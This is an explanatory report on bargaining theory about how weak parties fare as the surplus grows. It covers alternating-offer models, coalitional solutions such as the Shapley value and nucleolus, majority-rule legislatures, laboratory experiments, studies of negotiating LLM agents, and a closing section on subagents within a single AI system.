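The principle depends on when a party can leave. In face-to-face bargaining, a party who wants to leave usually has to hear one more offer first. Shaked studied markets where a trader can make an offer by telephone and hang up if the other side refuses. There, the threat that an offer is final may or may not be credible, and several equilibria exist. Ponsatí and Sákovics (1998), in *Rubinstein bargaining with two-sided outside options*, found a continuous range of equilibria when both players can leave after any refusal, even if leaving is worth nothing to them. Some involve long delays.

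### Complete information and stationary play

All of these results assume complete information, meaning that each side knows exactly how impatient the other is and what the other could get elsewhere. This is largely why the parties agree at once in Rubinstein's game. If they could foresee a later agreement, they would both prefer to have it now. A party whose impatience is private has a reason to refuse a fair offer in order to look patient. Binmore and colleagues report that theorists commonly use hidden preferences to explain why rational bargainers fail to agree.

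The single solution also requires that the parties can divide the total finely. If they can split a dollar only into whole cents and both have a discount factor above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium, because waiting a round costs less than a cent. With ten dollars, this happens only if both discount factors are above 0.999. A larger total therefore makes the model's prediction more reliable.

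With two parties and a finely divisible total, Rubinstein could show that there is only one equilibrium without assuming stationary play, in which each party behaves the same way whenever it faces the same situation. With three or more parties who must all agree, that result depends on the assumption. Shaked showed that if three players take turns making offers and each has a discount factor of at least ½, any division can be an equilibrium. Stationary play leaves only one, which, with a discount factor of 0.90, gives the players about 37%, 33% and 30%, in the order in which they propose. But the assumption also restricts what the players believe. If a player whose plan is to offer an equal split has demanded 60% every time so far, the others must still expect an equal split in the next round.

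The outside-option principle needs a similar assumption when the outside option is itself a negotiation. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* (Abreu and Manea, 2025) considers a seller who can approach either of two buyers. If the good is worth 100 to one and 60 to the other, stationary play by patient parties leads to a price of about 60. The buyer who values the good at 100 gains about 40, as the weak party did when the strong party had an outside option of 60.

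Without stationary play, the price can be anywhere from 50 to 100. It can fall below 60 if everyone expects the seller to return to the same buyer after a failed negotiation, because the buyers then hardly compete. It can rise towards 100 if the first buyer expects that refusing would send the seller into long, fruitless talks with the other buyer. Abreu and Manea show that the principle still holds if a failed negotiation does not greatly raise a buyer's relative chance of getting the good, and if the seller never approaches a buyer in the hope of being refused.

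Growth reduces this uncertainty if chance decides which buyer the seller meets in each round. When the good is worth 100 to one buyer and 60 to the other, the price can be as high as 100 or as low as about 58. If its value to the first buyer rises to 200 while the other's stays at 60, the price is about 100 in every equilibrium, and the first buyer gets half the total. If the seller chooses whom to approach, the price after the increase can still be anywhere from 100 to 200, and the first buyer may gain nothing.

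## How do weak players fare when coalitions can form?

With three or more players, some can often make a deal that leaves the others out, so a player who is easy to replace gets little or nothing. If the surplus grows only when everyone works together, that player usually gets more, sometimes an equal share. If the surplus that smaller groups can produce also grows, the player may gain nothing or lose.

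Suppose A owns a workshop, and B and C are mechanics. A can make 60 with either mechanic. B and C can make nothing without A, and nobody can make anything alone. All three together make S, which is at least 60, and they can divide it as they like.

The core is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on by leaving. A and B could make 60 without C, so they must receive at least 60 between them, which leaves C at most S − 60. The same limit applies to B. When S is 60, the core contains only one division, in which A gets 60 and the mechanics get nothing. If B received one unit, A and C would have 59 between them and could make 60 by leaving.

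The limit on each mechanic's payoff rises to 30 when S is 90, to 120 when S is 180 and to 240 when S is 300. But the core never guarantees the mechanics anything, because giving the whole total to A is in the core at every S, so their payoff depends on which solution is used.

### Four ways to divide the total

The Shapley value imagines that the players join in a random order and that each receives what they add to the group already there. A player's payoff is the average over all orders. With three players there are six orders. B adds 60 in the one order where B comes second, after A, and S − 60 in the two orders where B comes last. In the other three, B adds nothing. B's average is therefore

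[60 + 2(S − 60)] / 6 = S/3 − 10

and A's is S/3 + 20. At S = 60 the mechanics get 10 each. This is outside the core, because A and B receive only 50 together. The Shapley value enters the core when S reaches 75.

A coalition's gain from staying is what its members receive minus what they could make without the others. The nucleolus makes the smallest of these gains as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. If each mechanic gets b, a mechanic gains b by staying, while A and one mechanic together gain S − b − 60. Until S reaches 180, the nucleolus makes these two gains equal, so b = (S − 60)/2 and A gets 60. Once S passes 180, the three individuals have the smallest gains, so everyone gets S/3. The per-capita nucleolus, a variant that divides each coalition's gain by its number of members, gives A the first 60 units and splits the rest equally among all three.

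The fourth is the coalitional Nash solution, which is the division with the largest Nash product among those that no coalition would reject. *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution* (Compte and Jehiel, 2010) defines it this way. An equal split has the largest product, so each player gets S/3 unless the core rules it out. The core does so while S is below 90, because the mechanics' limit of S − 60 is then less than S/3. Vohra and Ray also study a version that counts only credible threats, shown in the last row of the table. Each cell shows A's payoff first, then each mechanic's.

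| Solution | S = 60 | S = 90 | S = 180 | S = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 40 and 10 | 50 and 20 | 80 and 50 | 120 and 90 |
| Nucleolus | 60 and 0 | 60 and 15 | 60 and 60 | 100 and 100 |
| Per-capita nucleolus | 60 and 0 | 70 and 10 | 100 and 40 | 140 and 80 |
| Coalitional Nash, fixed threats | 60 and 0 | 30 and 30 | 60 and 60 | 100 and 100 |
| Coalitional Nash, credible threats | 30 and 15 | 30 and 30 | 60 and 60 | 100 and 100 |

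Under every solution, each mechanic gains as the total grows, and each mechanic's share of it rises until it reaches or approaches a third. A's lead over each mechanic stays at 30 under the Shapley value and at 60 under the per-capita nucleolus, but disappears under the other solutions.

When coalitions can form, growth in the surplus can hurt the strong player. Under the coalitional Nash solution with fixed threats, A's payoff falls from 60 to 30 as S rises from 60 to 90. Each extra unit of surplus raises the limit on each mechanic's payoff by one, so together the mechanics gain two and A loses one. A's payoff does not return to 60 until S reaches 180. A got everything at S = 60 only because it needed only one of the mechanics, whereas the extra output requires both.

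### Why threats act as limits

Vohra and Ray extend the outside-option principle to coalitions. What a coalition could get by leaving limits the agreement but is not subtracted from its members' payoffs. They derive this from axioms, without assuming a particular order of offers. Scale invariance requires the solution to subtract each individual's disagreement payoff, but there is no comparable requirement to subtract what a group could get.

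They need one new axiom to rule out such subtraction. It applies when a solution chooses between two agreements that no coalition would reject. With threats held fixed, there must be some way to scale up each player's payoffs, by a factor that is the same in both agreements, without changing which agreement the solution chooses.

In their example, three players choose between payoffs of (3, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 4). Players 1 and 2 could leave together, with 6 for one of them and nothing for the other. If a rule credits each of them with one unit for this threat and subtracts it before multiplying the payoffs, the two agreements tie, because 2 × 2 × 1 = 1 × 1 × 4. If everyone's payoffs then grow, in whatever proportions, the second agreement always has the larger product, because subtracting one unit matters less when payoffs are larger. The new axiom forbids this change. Vohra and Ray consider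 the axiom natural and weak, though someone who believes groups should get credit for their threats has little reason to accept it.

When a threat to leave only sets a minimum that the split must meet, it stops mattering once an equal split meets that minimum. If the most that A and one mechanic can earn together stays at 60, an equal three-way split of any total above 90 gives the pair more than 60, so their threat to leave has no effect.

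### Which threats are credible?

The core assumes that A and C could leave and divide their 60 in any way. If B had one unit and C had none, A could offer C half a unit and keep 59.5. Vohra and Ray question whether C would settle for half a unit after leaving, since A and C would then be two bargainers who each need the other. The same solution would give them 30 each. The only credible threat is therefore that A and a mechanic leave and split the 60 equally.

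A pair will leave only if both members gain, so giving A 30 units is enough to prevent it. At S = 60, the product is largest under this condition when A gets 30 and each mechanic gets 15. As S rises to 90, A still gets 30 and the mechanics split the entire increase.

A weak outsider benefits for the same reason. Suppose players 1 and 2 can make 80 without player 3, all three can make 100, and no other group can make anything. With fixed threats, the solution is 40, 40 and 20. With credible threats, players 1 and 2 would leave only if both had less than 40, so giving one of them 40 is enough to keep them from leaving. The other two players, including player 3, get 30 each. If the total rises to 120, everyone gets 40. Vohra and Ray describe this as a "pragmatic" ethic, in which the players come as close to equality as they can without driving a coalition away.

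When players can transfer payoffs freely and no group's actions affect outsiders, the solution is easy to compute because one need only check whether a coalition could do better by splitting its own output equally. The whole group can always find an agreement if it produces at least as much as any two separate coalitions combined, even when the core is empty.

However, the 15 units for each mechanic depend on A being unable to go back to B after leaving with C. In Vohra and Ray's theory, a group that has left can split up further, but its members cannot make deals with outsiders, so A cannot turn to B if C asks for 30. If A could, the mechanics would compete and their shares would fall.

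Compte and Jehiel's bargaining model includes such competition. In each round, a randomly chosen player proposes a deal, and only one team may form. If S is 60 and all three players are equally likely to propose, A can expect 44 and each mechanic 8 with a discount factor of 0.90. With a discount factor of 0.99, A can expect about 58 and each mechanic about 1. A mechanic who refuses an offer may lose the job to the other one, while A will be part of any deal. The credible-threat result therefore fits cases where leaving commits the partners to each other, and the core fits cases where A can keep bargaining with either mechanic.

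### When smaller groups grow too

So far only the whole group has become more productive. Suppose S rises from 90 to 100, while what A can make with one mechanic rises from 60 to 90. A now loses little by dismissing a mechanic. Each mechanic's payoff falls from 20 to 18.3 under the Shapley value, from 15 to 5 under the nucleolus, and from 30 to 10 under the coalitional Nash solution with fixed threats. Under the coalitional Nash solution with credible threats, it falls only from 30 to 27.5, because a mechanic who left with A would now demand 45 of the 90 they could make together.

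Under the Shapley value, each additional unit that A can make with B alone raises A's and B's payoffs by a sixth of a unit each and lowers C's by a third. If A can also make an additional unit with C alone, B loses a third of a unit from that change and ends up a sixth worse off overall, because C, who can replace B as A's partner, has become more productive too.

Growth can also break up the whole group when outsiders affect a coalition's profits. Vohra and Ray study firms that sell the same product and can form a cartel. Suppose three firms have unit costs of 1, 3 and 5, and the price starts at 15 and falls by 1 for each unit sold. Together they could earn 49. A firm that leaves can expect the other two to stay together, so the three firms would earn 28.4, 11.1 and 4.0, in that order, if each left on its own. These profits sum to 43.6, so the cartel can give every firm at least what it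 would earn by leaving. With equal bargaining weights, the solution gives 9.4 to the firm with the highest cost.

If demand grows so that the most any buyer would pay is 23, the cartel could earn 121. But the firms could earn 64, 36 and 21.8 by leaving, a total of 121.8, so no division of the cartel's profit keeps all three in it. Two of them form a smaller cartel and compete with the third. The high-cost firm earns 11, 15 or 21.8, depending on which two firms join. This is more than it earned before, but its share of what the three could have earned together falls from 19% to 18% or less.

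### Solutions that never punish growth

The monotonicity axioms for bargaining problems have counterparts for coalitions. Aggregate monotonicity requires that nobody lose when only the whole group's total grows. Coalitional monotonicity requires that no member of a coalition lose when that coalition can make more and all others can make the same as before.

The Shapley value meets both requirements. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) uses a stronger condition, that a player must not lose if what they add to every coalition stays the same or rises. The Shapley value is the only symmetric solution that meets this condition and divides the entire total.

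The proof uses the fact that, under this condition, a player's payoff can depend only on what that player adds to each coalition. It starts with a game in which all players are interchangeable and must get equal payoffs, then builds any other game by changing the value of cooperation within particular groups. Players outside a group add the same amounts as before, so their payoffs cannot change, and symmetry determines how the group's members share the rest.

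The nucleolus does not even satisfy aggregate monotonicity. Megiddo showed this in 1974 with a nine-player game. Hokari (2000), in *The nucleolus is not aggregate-monotonic on the domain of convex games*, found that four players are enough, even in a convex game. In a convex game, a player adds at least as much to a large coalition as to a smaller one within it. The workshop game is convex once S reaches 120, because a second mechanic then adds at least as much as the first.

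Young, Okada and Hashimoto (1982), in *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development*, studied 18 municipalities in southern Sweden that could share a water system, and treated them as six groups. Separate systems would cost 108.6 million kronor and a joint one 83.8 million. Under the nucleolus, Kävlinge and Lomma, the group with the smallest population, would pay 5.00 million. If the joint system cost 4 million more and the alternatives cost the same, they would pay less, 4.51 million.

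Read in reverse, this example shows a weak player losing from growth. When the joint saving rises from 20.8 to 24.8 million, the group's share falls from 6.40 to 5.91 million. At the lower cost, where the saving is larger, the coalitions with the least to gain include single groups, such as the one around Ängelholm. At the higher cost, they include coalitions of five groups, which bear nearly all of the extra cost. The nucleolus therefore protects different coalitions in the two cases, and a group outside the newly protected ones can lose.

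The Shapley value splits the extra 4 million equally among the six groups. But under it, one set of three neighbouring groups would together pay 430,000 kronor more than they would for their own system, so they would have a reason to leave. The planners chose to share costs by population. In this study, Malmö's group would pay 34.2 million under that rule for water it could supply itself for 20.8 million.

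A solution can be in the core and still satisfy aggregate monotonicity. The per-capita nucleolus does both, and it is monotonic because it splits any change in the total equally. But it may give part of the total to players who contribute nothing to any coalition. *Aggregate monotonic stable single-valued solutions for cooperative games* (2012) proved that other solutions can have both properties while giving such players nothing.

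Not everyone accepts aggregate monotonicity as a requirement. *On (non-) monotonicity of cooperative solutions* (2010) gives a four-player example from economics in which the property is unappealing. A's loss in the workshop is also easy to defend, because growth left A unable to play the mechanics off against each other.

### Why stability and monotonicity clash

Coalitional monotonicity is harder to combine with the core. In *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985), Young proved that with five or more players, no coalitionally monotonic solution always selects a core allocation when one exists. In *Core and monotonic allocation methods* (1998), Housman and Clark extended this result to four players and found infinitely many solutions that meet both conditions for three players.

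Izquierdo and Rafels, in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games*, prove the result with a family of examples, the simplest of which involves gloves. Lena and Leo each have a left glove, and Rita and Ron each have a right one. A pair sells for 10, so the four can make 20. The allocation that gives each of them 5 is in the core.

Now a new buyer offers 20 for the gloves of Lena, Leo and Rita. These three must get the whole 20, or they would leave, so Ron gets nothing. But Ron would then accept almost any share of the price to sell a pair with Lena or Leo, so Lena and Leo must each get at least 10. The core therefore now gives Rita zero, even though the new offer has made her coalition more productive.

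A coalitionally monotonic solution that always lies in the core would therefore have to give Rita nothing before the offer too. The same argument applies to Ron if the new buyer wants his glove instead of Rita's, and to Lena and Leo if the buyer wants both right gloves and one left glove. All four would have to get zero in the original game, although they have 20 to divide.

Rita's coalition as a whole still gains, since its members' combined payoff rises from 15 to 20. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that the nucleolus satisfies this weaker requirement, that a coalition's combined payoff must not fall. This helps Rita little unless the other two compensate her.

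Samet and Kalai proved that self-interested players who can choose how much to cooperate will cooperate fully if and only if the solution is monotonic. The egalitarian solutions they studied meet this condition, but they may give a coalition a reason to leave. A division that keeps coalitions from leaving may instead discourage some players from contributing.

The conflict disappears in some settings. In convex games, the Shapley value is always in the core, so a single solution has both properties. Azar, Devanur and colleagues (2010) found in *Monotonicity in bargaining networks* that the nucleolus and two other core solutions satisfy a monotonicity property in networks of bargainers. But Arin Aguirre (2010) reports in *Monotonic core solutions* that the nucleolus and its per-capita version violate a different monotonicity property even in convex games.

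### Majority rule

Under majority rule, growth need not help those left out of the majority coalition at all. In Baron and Ferejohn's 1989 model of a legislature, a randomly chosen member proposes a division of S. If a majority accepts, the proposal takes effect; otherwise, the process repeats with a new random draw.

Suppose five equally patient members are each equally likely to propose. By symmetry, each can expect S/5 in the next round, which is worth δS/5 now, where δ is the discount factor. The proposer needs two more votes, so she offers two members that amount each and the other two nothing. If members are very patient, the proposer keeps 60% and her two partners get 20% each. With a discount factor of 0.80, she keeps 68% and they get 16% each.

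These percentages do not depend on S. If the total rises from 100 to 1,000, the proposer's payoff rises from 60 to 600 and each partner's from 20 to 200, while the two excluded members still get zero. Any three members can take the whole total without the other two, so a larger total does not make the excluded members more useful.

Before the draw, however, all five members have the same expected share of 20%. Each has a one in five chance of proposing and a two in five chance of being a partner, which gives 0.2 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 20%. If the budget grows from 100 to 1,000, each member's expected amount rises from 20 to 200. Members who divide many budgets may each get close to a fifth overall, but a member who divides only one has a 40% chance of getting nothing.

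These results assume stationary play. Baron and Ferejohn found that if members can instead reward and punish one another for past votes, patient members can sustain almost any division. Exclusion can have causes other than random proposals. Vohra and Ray's solution also gives two of the five members nothing, because any three could leave with a third of the total each.

A player who would otherwise be left out can gain from growth that requires everyone to cooperate. Suppose any two of three players can make 80. If all three together also make 80, Vohra and Ray's solution gives two players 40 each and the third nothing. If all three can make 100, the third gets 20, and if they can make 120, each gets 40. All of the growth from 80 to 120 therefore goes to the third player.

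### The advantage of being a cheap partner

When every member must agree, risk aversion usually lowers a bargainer's payoff. Harrington showed in 1990 that it can raise the payoff when a proposal doesn't need everyone's vote. A risk-averse member accepts a smaller share because refusing might lead to exclusion, so proposers include that member more often, which can more than make up for the smaller share.

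Impatience works in a similar way. Suppose four of the five members have a discount factor of 0.95 and the fifth has 0.80. If all five must agree, the impatient member expects 5.9% of the total and the others 23.5% each. Under majority rule, the impatient member expects 22.9% and the others 19.3% each. Proposers favor the impatient member as a partner, which raises its expected payoff until it demands as much for its vote as anyone else, 18.3% of the total. It is then left out of the coalition 24% of the time, and each of the others 44%.

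A low chance of proposing need not hurt a member much either. If one of five very patient members proposes only 5% of the time, it can expect 5% of the total under unanimity but 20% under majority rule. It can expect 20% because the other proposers include it as a partner in 85% of agreements.

A satiable member, who wants only ten units, does even better relative to its needs. With a discount factor of 0.95, a proposer must offer it about 7.9 units for its vote, whether the total is 100 or 1,000, because it never expects more than ten. The other members require far more for their votes, so every proposer includes it, though its share of the total shrinks as S grows.

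*Endogenous Limits on Veto Power in Dynamic Bargaining* (Sethi and Verriest, 2025) studies repeated decisions in which one player can veto any change to the status quo. That player sometimes benefits from giving the others more influence over proposals, because the added influence can stop them from cooperating with each other. Weak players who rely on acting together can therefore end up worse off when each of them gains power.

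## What do experiments with people and AI agents show?

Few experiments increase the total while keeping the weaker side's disadvantage the same, and their results depend on the kind of weakness. People who can only accept or refuse an offer accept a smaller percentage when the stakes are very high. People who don't know the size of the total may gain little when it is large. When AI agents bargained over a larger total, impatient buyers got a larger share of it and impatient sellers got a smaller share. Most other experiments change what each side gets without a deal, how much each side values the resource, or how skilled the bargainers are.

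### Equal gains or equal sacrifices

Suppose two players divide 60 tokens, worth 2 cents each to the first player and 1 cent each to the second. Under equal gains, the first player gets 20 tokens and both earn 40 cents. Under equal sacrifices, the first player gets 40 tokens, and each earns 40 cents less than the most they could have earned. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, which ignore differences in scale, give each player 30 tokens.

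Nydegger and Owen ran an experiment of this kind in 1974 in which the players could not pay each other afterwards. Nalebuff reports that the agreements were closer to equal sacrifices than to equal gains. Other accounts say the players equalised their money earnings, which would be equal gains, so the experiment is weak evidence for either standard.

Roth and Malouf's 1979 experiment gives clearer evidence. Each player had a separate prize, and each pair bargained over how to divide the chances of winning. In the third game, one prize was worth three times as much as the other. By Nalebuff's count, three of the nine reported agreements gave exactly equal gains and five came close. The remaining pair went beyond equal sacrifices, almost to the agreement with the largest combined gain. When players knew only the value of their own prize, they tended to split the chances equally.

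People who can compare their earnings often aim for equal earnings, which is the egalitarian solution with money as the common scale. If they kept doing so as the total grew, both sides would gain. But these experiments varied what the resource was worth to each player and were not designed to test what happens when there is more of it.

### Outside options and spending limits

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested deal-me-out in 1989 by having two players take turns proposing how to divide £7, which shrank with each refusal. One player could leave and take an outside option of £0, £2 or £4. Under deal-me-out, only the £4 option should change the division.

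| Outside option | Its holder's payoff under deal-me-out | Its holder's payoff when splitting the difference |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | £3.50 | £3.50 |
| £2 | £3.50 | £4.50 |
| £4 | £4.00 | £5.50 |

The agreements were closer to deal-me-out. The experiment varied the outside option but not the total, so it supports the theory's claims about growth only indirectly. Under deal-me-out, if the same players had bargained over £14, the £4 option would not have affected the split, and the player without an option would have received £7 instead of £3.

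A buyer can also be weak because they lack money. Suppose a seller can produce any quantity q at a cost of q, and the buyer values it at 4√q. If the buyer has plenty of money, the two sides trade 4 units for a payment of 6, and each gains 2. If the buyer has only 4 to spend, theory predicts that they trade less and their combined gain is smaller.

| Solution | Buyer and seller gain, buyer has 4 | Buyer and seller gain, buyer has at least 6 |
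|---|---|---|
| Nash | 2.14 and 1.64 | 2.00 and 2.00 |
| Egalitarian | 1.86 and 1.86 | 2.00 and 2.00 |

Removing the limit on the buyer's spending lets the trade create more value. The buyer still ends up worse off under the Nash solution, but both sides gain under the egalitarian solution, which belongs to Kalai's proportional family.

Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2021), in *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints*, tested Nash's bargaining solution and Kalai's proportional solution in the laboratory. Buyers and sellers negotiated how much the seller would produce and how much the buyer would pay. When buyers had enough money, the agreements implied that the two sides had equal bargaining power. The two solutions predict different agreements when buyers' money is limited, and in that case the agreements fitted Kalai's solution better. Of the experiments with people, this one comes closest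 to testing whether growth in the surplus can hurt one side, and its result favours Kalai's solution, under which growth hurts neither side.

### Higher stakes in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player makes a single offer and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. In theory the responder gets nothing, but many people refuse low offers, which gives responders some bargaining power.

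In 2011, Andersen, Ertaç, Gneezy, Hoffman and List tested whether responders still refuse low offers when much more money is involved. They ran the ultimatum game in Indian villages with totals from 20 to 20,000 rupees. Their instructions encouraged low offers, because ordinary games produce too few to study. Responders were less likely to refuse an offer of a given percentage when the total was larger, and refusals approached zero at the highest stakes.

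This is what one would expect if people will pay only a limited amount to punish an unfair offer. A responder willing to give up $20 would refuse anything below 20% of $100 but only offers below 2% of $1,000. A proposer who knew this could offer $20 in both cases and keep all of the extra $900.

Most proposers don't seem to offer a smaller percentage when the stakes rise. A 2019 meta-analysis by Larney, Rotella and Barclay found that the size of the stakes had little effect on the percentages people offered in ultimatum games. If the percentage stays the same, the responder gains in proportion to the total. Responders lose bargaining power as the stakes rise because they become less willing to refuse low percentages, but they may still benefit from the proposer's caution or sense of fairness.

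### When only one side knows the total

In an experiment Camerer, Nave and Smith published in 2019, pairs of players had ten seconds to divide an amount that varied from $1 to $6. One player knew the amount and the other knew only the range, so the less informed player had the same disadvantage whatever the total.

The informed player has a reason to understate the total. If the total is $6, a player who reports it honestly and splits it equally keeps $3, while one who claims it is $4 hands over $2 and keeps $4. Honesty earns at least as much as lying only if talks fail at least a quarter of the time when the claimed total is $4, because a 75% chance of keeping $4 is worth $3 on average. An uninformed player who wants half of every total must therefore accept that talks will often fail when the total is small.

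The alternative is to agree every time the total is large. But then the uninformed player must get the same amount however much the total grows within this range, because the informed player would otherwise always claim that the total was the one requiring the smallest payment.

Camerer and his co-authors found that talks failed more often when the total was small, and that players who did divide a small total usually split it equally. With large totals, most payoffs were close either to an equal split or to the payoffs predicted for players who always agree. Some uninformed players therefore got their full share of the growth, while others got little or none. The informed player's advantage here comes entirely from private information, so the result is only weak evidence about how a party fares when everyone can see its weakness.

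### Stronger and weaker AI agents

AI agents built on large language models have begun to negotiate for companies and individuals. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that a more capable agent helps its opponent by finding better deals but also hurts it by taking more of the gains, in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML.

In the study, over 30 AI models played more than 5,000 games in which they divided items, negotiated a treaty or chose which projects to fund from a shared budget. The study measured capability by the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. More capable agents raised the combined payoff, but they also took more from weaker opponents. Play changed from fair to exploitative as capability increased, within the range that current models cover.

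The weaker agent ends up ahead only if the larger total outweighs its smaller share. Suppose two equal agents would each get 50 from a deal worth 100. If a stronger opponent raises the total to 120 and takes 55% of it, the weaker agent gets 54. If the opponent takes 65%, the weaker agent gets 42. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not necessarily make everyone better off.

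Gaps in capability had less effect on treaty bargaining than on the other two games. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that when the agents' interests conflicted strongly, results no longer changed consistently in one direction as capability rose.

A Princeton thesis with the same title, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), explains that the researchers measured exploitation by comparing each agent's payoff with a fair benchmark. For the items and the treaty, the benchmark is the Nash solution. For the budget, it is a rule under which each agent pays towards a project according to how much it values the project. Exploitation was strongest in the first two games. In the budget game, agents had more trouble coordinating when money was scarce, which left less for a strong agent to take. Early tests with more than two agents suggested that stronger agents can keep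 or increase their advantage through coalitions.

These games vary the agents' skill and the amount of conflict between them. The total grows because the agents bargain better, which is also what makes one side weak. If the total grew for an outside reason and the two agents stayed the same, the effect could be different.

Bargaining skill also depends on more than the size of the model. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters on 802 products. Before training, it opened with offers close to the most it could pay. After it learned to open low and then persuade the seller, it got better prices than models more than ten times its size. Its reward was the fraction of the possible saving it captured, so half of a $10 saving counted as much as half of a $1,000 one.

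Better information does not always strengthen an agent either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had models negotiate ten terms of a car sale, with 100 trials per condition. Agents that received a summary of the other side's priorities identified them correctly, but often used this knowledge to make concessions without asking for enough in return.

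When both sides had this information, their combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148, but the sellers' average score fell. Each side's score runs from 0 for no deal to 1 for its ideal contract. The sellers' score also fell when only they had the information, while the buyers' score rose strongly. The sellers did worse because of poor bargaining.

### Patience, skill and provider

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller could make a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer could resell it for $60. They had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and both earned nothing if they failed. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low.

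Impatience weakened AI buyers and sellers much less than the theory predicted. Each agent's instructions stated both sides' discount factors. When the buyer's was 0.4 and the seller's 0.9, the buyer's share of the surplus in the theoretical equilibrium was about 13%, but the AI buyers got 40%. With the numbers reversed, the seller's equilibrium share was about 9%, but the AI sellers got 29%.

Liang and Xu compared how patience, the model's capability tier, the buyer's demand and who proposed first affected the division. Patience still had the strongest influence. It accounted for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that these four factors explained, but together they explained only about 15% of all the variation. The model's provider, which was not one of the four, made a large difference.

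| Flagship model | Share as buyer against itself | Share as buyer against the other two | Share as seller against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 38% | 55% | 43% |
| Gemini-3-Pro (Google) | 54% | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 91% | 60% | 27% |

When Alibaba's model bargained with itself, the buyer took nearly all the surplus. Its results against other providers' models suggest that this happened because it was a very weak seller, not a very strong buyer. Its offers as a seller were mostly its costs plus a modest margin. It still found efficient deals as a buyer and belonged to the most capable of the three tiers, so a capable model can be a weak bargainer in one role.

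OpenAI's flagship model did better than its smaller, less capable model, GPT-5-mini. The next table shows the buyer's share when each model played each role.

| | Seller: GPT-5.2 | Seller: GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer: GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| Buyer: GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | 41.9% |

A GPT-5-mini seller kept 58% of the surplus against another GPT-5-mini but 48% against the flagship. Pairs of different models captured 96.8% of the possible surplus, compared with 96.1% for pairs of the same model, so the stronger agent's larger share came mostly at the weaker agent's expense. This differs from what Zhang and colleagues found, probably because these agents were already close to the maximum surplus and a better negotiator could add little.

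Extra computation did not reliably help a bargainer in either study. Liang and Xu ran GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort. More effort led to faster agreements but had no statistically significant effect on the division of the surplus.

The least capable tier of models also accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of negotiations, although it was instructed to refuse them. The flagship models never accepted one when they bargained against themselves. A simple check on the profit from each contract would protect a weak agent from such losses but would not make it a better bargainer.

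An agent's owner also partly chooses how patient it is, because the discount factor in its instructions need not match how much the owner really loses from delay. When the owner lost little from delay, with a true discount factor of 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers if their instructions gave the true figure. When the true figure was 0.7, seven of the nine did better as sellers with instructions that gave 0.9. Buyers varied more, and some earned more by appearing less patient than they were. These tests changed only one side's instructions, so the advantage of overstating patience might disappear if every owner did it.

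### A larger total with the same impatience

In one part of their work, Liang and Xu came close to testing how weak bargainers fare as the total grows. They doubled the retail price from $60 to $120 and left the seller's cost at $30. This tripled the margin on each unit and roughly tripled the surplus. The discount factors stayed the same, so in the basic alternating-offers model the shares should not have changed.

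| | Share at a retail price of $60 | Share at a retail price of $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient buyer, patient seller: buyer's share | 23.4% | 37.4% |
| Patient buyer, impatient seller: seller's share | 37.1% | 24.5% |

Both weak parties received more as the surplus grew. The impatient buyer's share rose by more than half, so the amount it received grew almost fivefold. The impatient seller's share fell by a third, so the amount it received only about doubled.

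The growth seems to have favoured buyers whether or not they were patient. The effect depended on the model. On average, the buyer's share rose from 39.8% to 67.1% with GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the three OpenAI models in this test, and from 41.9% to 50.4% with GPT-5-mini. With GPT-5.2 it rose from 37.9% to 40.7%, a change that could be due to chance.

Liang and Xu did not identify the cause. The sellers may have based their prices on their costs. When the retail price rises, the buyer receives the gain first, and a seller who adds a fixed margin to an unchanged cost never asks for a share of it. If sellers did price this way, a fall in their costs might have had the opposite effect, because the seller would receive that gain first and the buyer would have to bargain for a share.

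Larger margins also gave weak models more room for error. The share of GPT-4o-mini's deals that lost money for one side fell from 36% to 12%, although the share of its negotiations that failed rose from 9% to 15%.

This test has the right structure, but it covers only three models from one company. Each negotiated with a copy of itself, so the test shows how growth affects an impatient agent but not a less capable one. Neither side had an outside option, so the test also leaves out cases where growth improves the stronger side's outside option. Liang and Xu expect the shares and rankings to change as companies update their models, and stronger models were already in use by late 2026. A fuller test would pair a weak model with a strong one, increase the surplus from several sources and vary the stronger side's outside option separately.

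## What happens to a weak subagent inside an AI that combines several goals?

An AI system may contain several goals that compete for the same resources. If the system maximises a fixed weighted sum of the goals' utilities, a weak goal may receive everything, a fixed amount or nothing as those resources grow, depending on how the system's designers scaled the utilities. Other arrangements guarantee a weak goal part of the growth, but they depend on chance or enforcement, or give up some gains from trade.

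### Why treat one AI as several bargainers?

A subagent is a part of a system or mind that theorists model as having its own goal. The model suits a system with conflicting tendencies, such as a person who wants both to work and to sleep. In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo makes three assumptions. The first is that goals act like subagents that understand their situation and protect their own interests. The second is that the system also has a goal of making its other goals more systematic, and that this goal bargains with the others over how they change. The third is that outside incentives affect the subagents' bargaining positions but don't determine what the system does.

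Ngo calls this speculative. Even if a whole system understands its situation, a small part of it may not. Training may change goals without any subagent's consent, and agreements between subagents have no outside enforcer. But if the assumptions hold, a weak subagent may keep influence it secured before the others became more capable, much as childhood goals still influence an adult.

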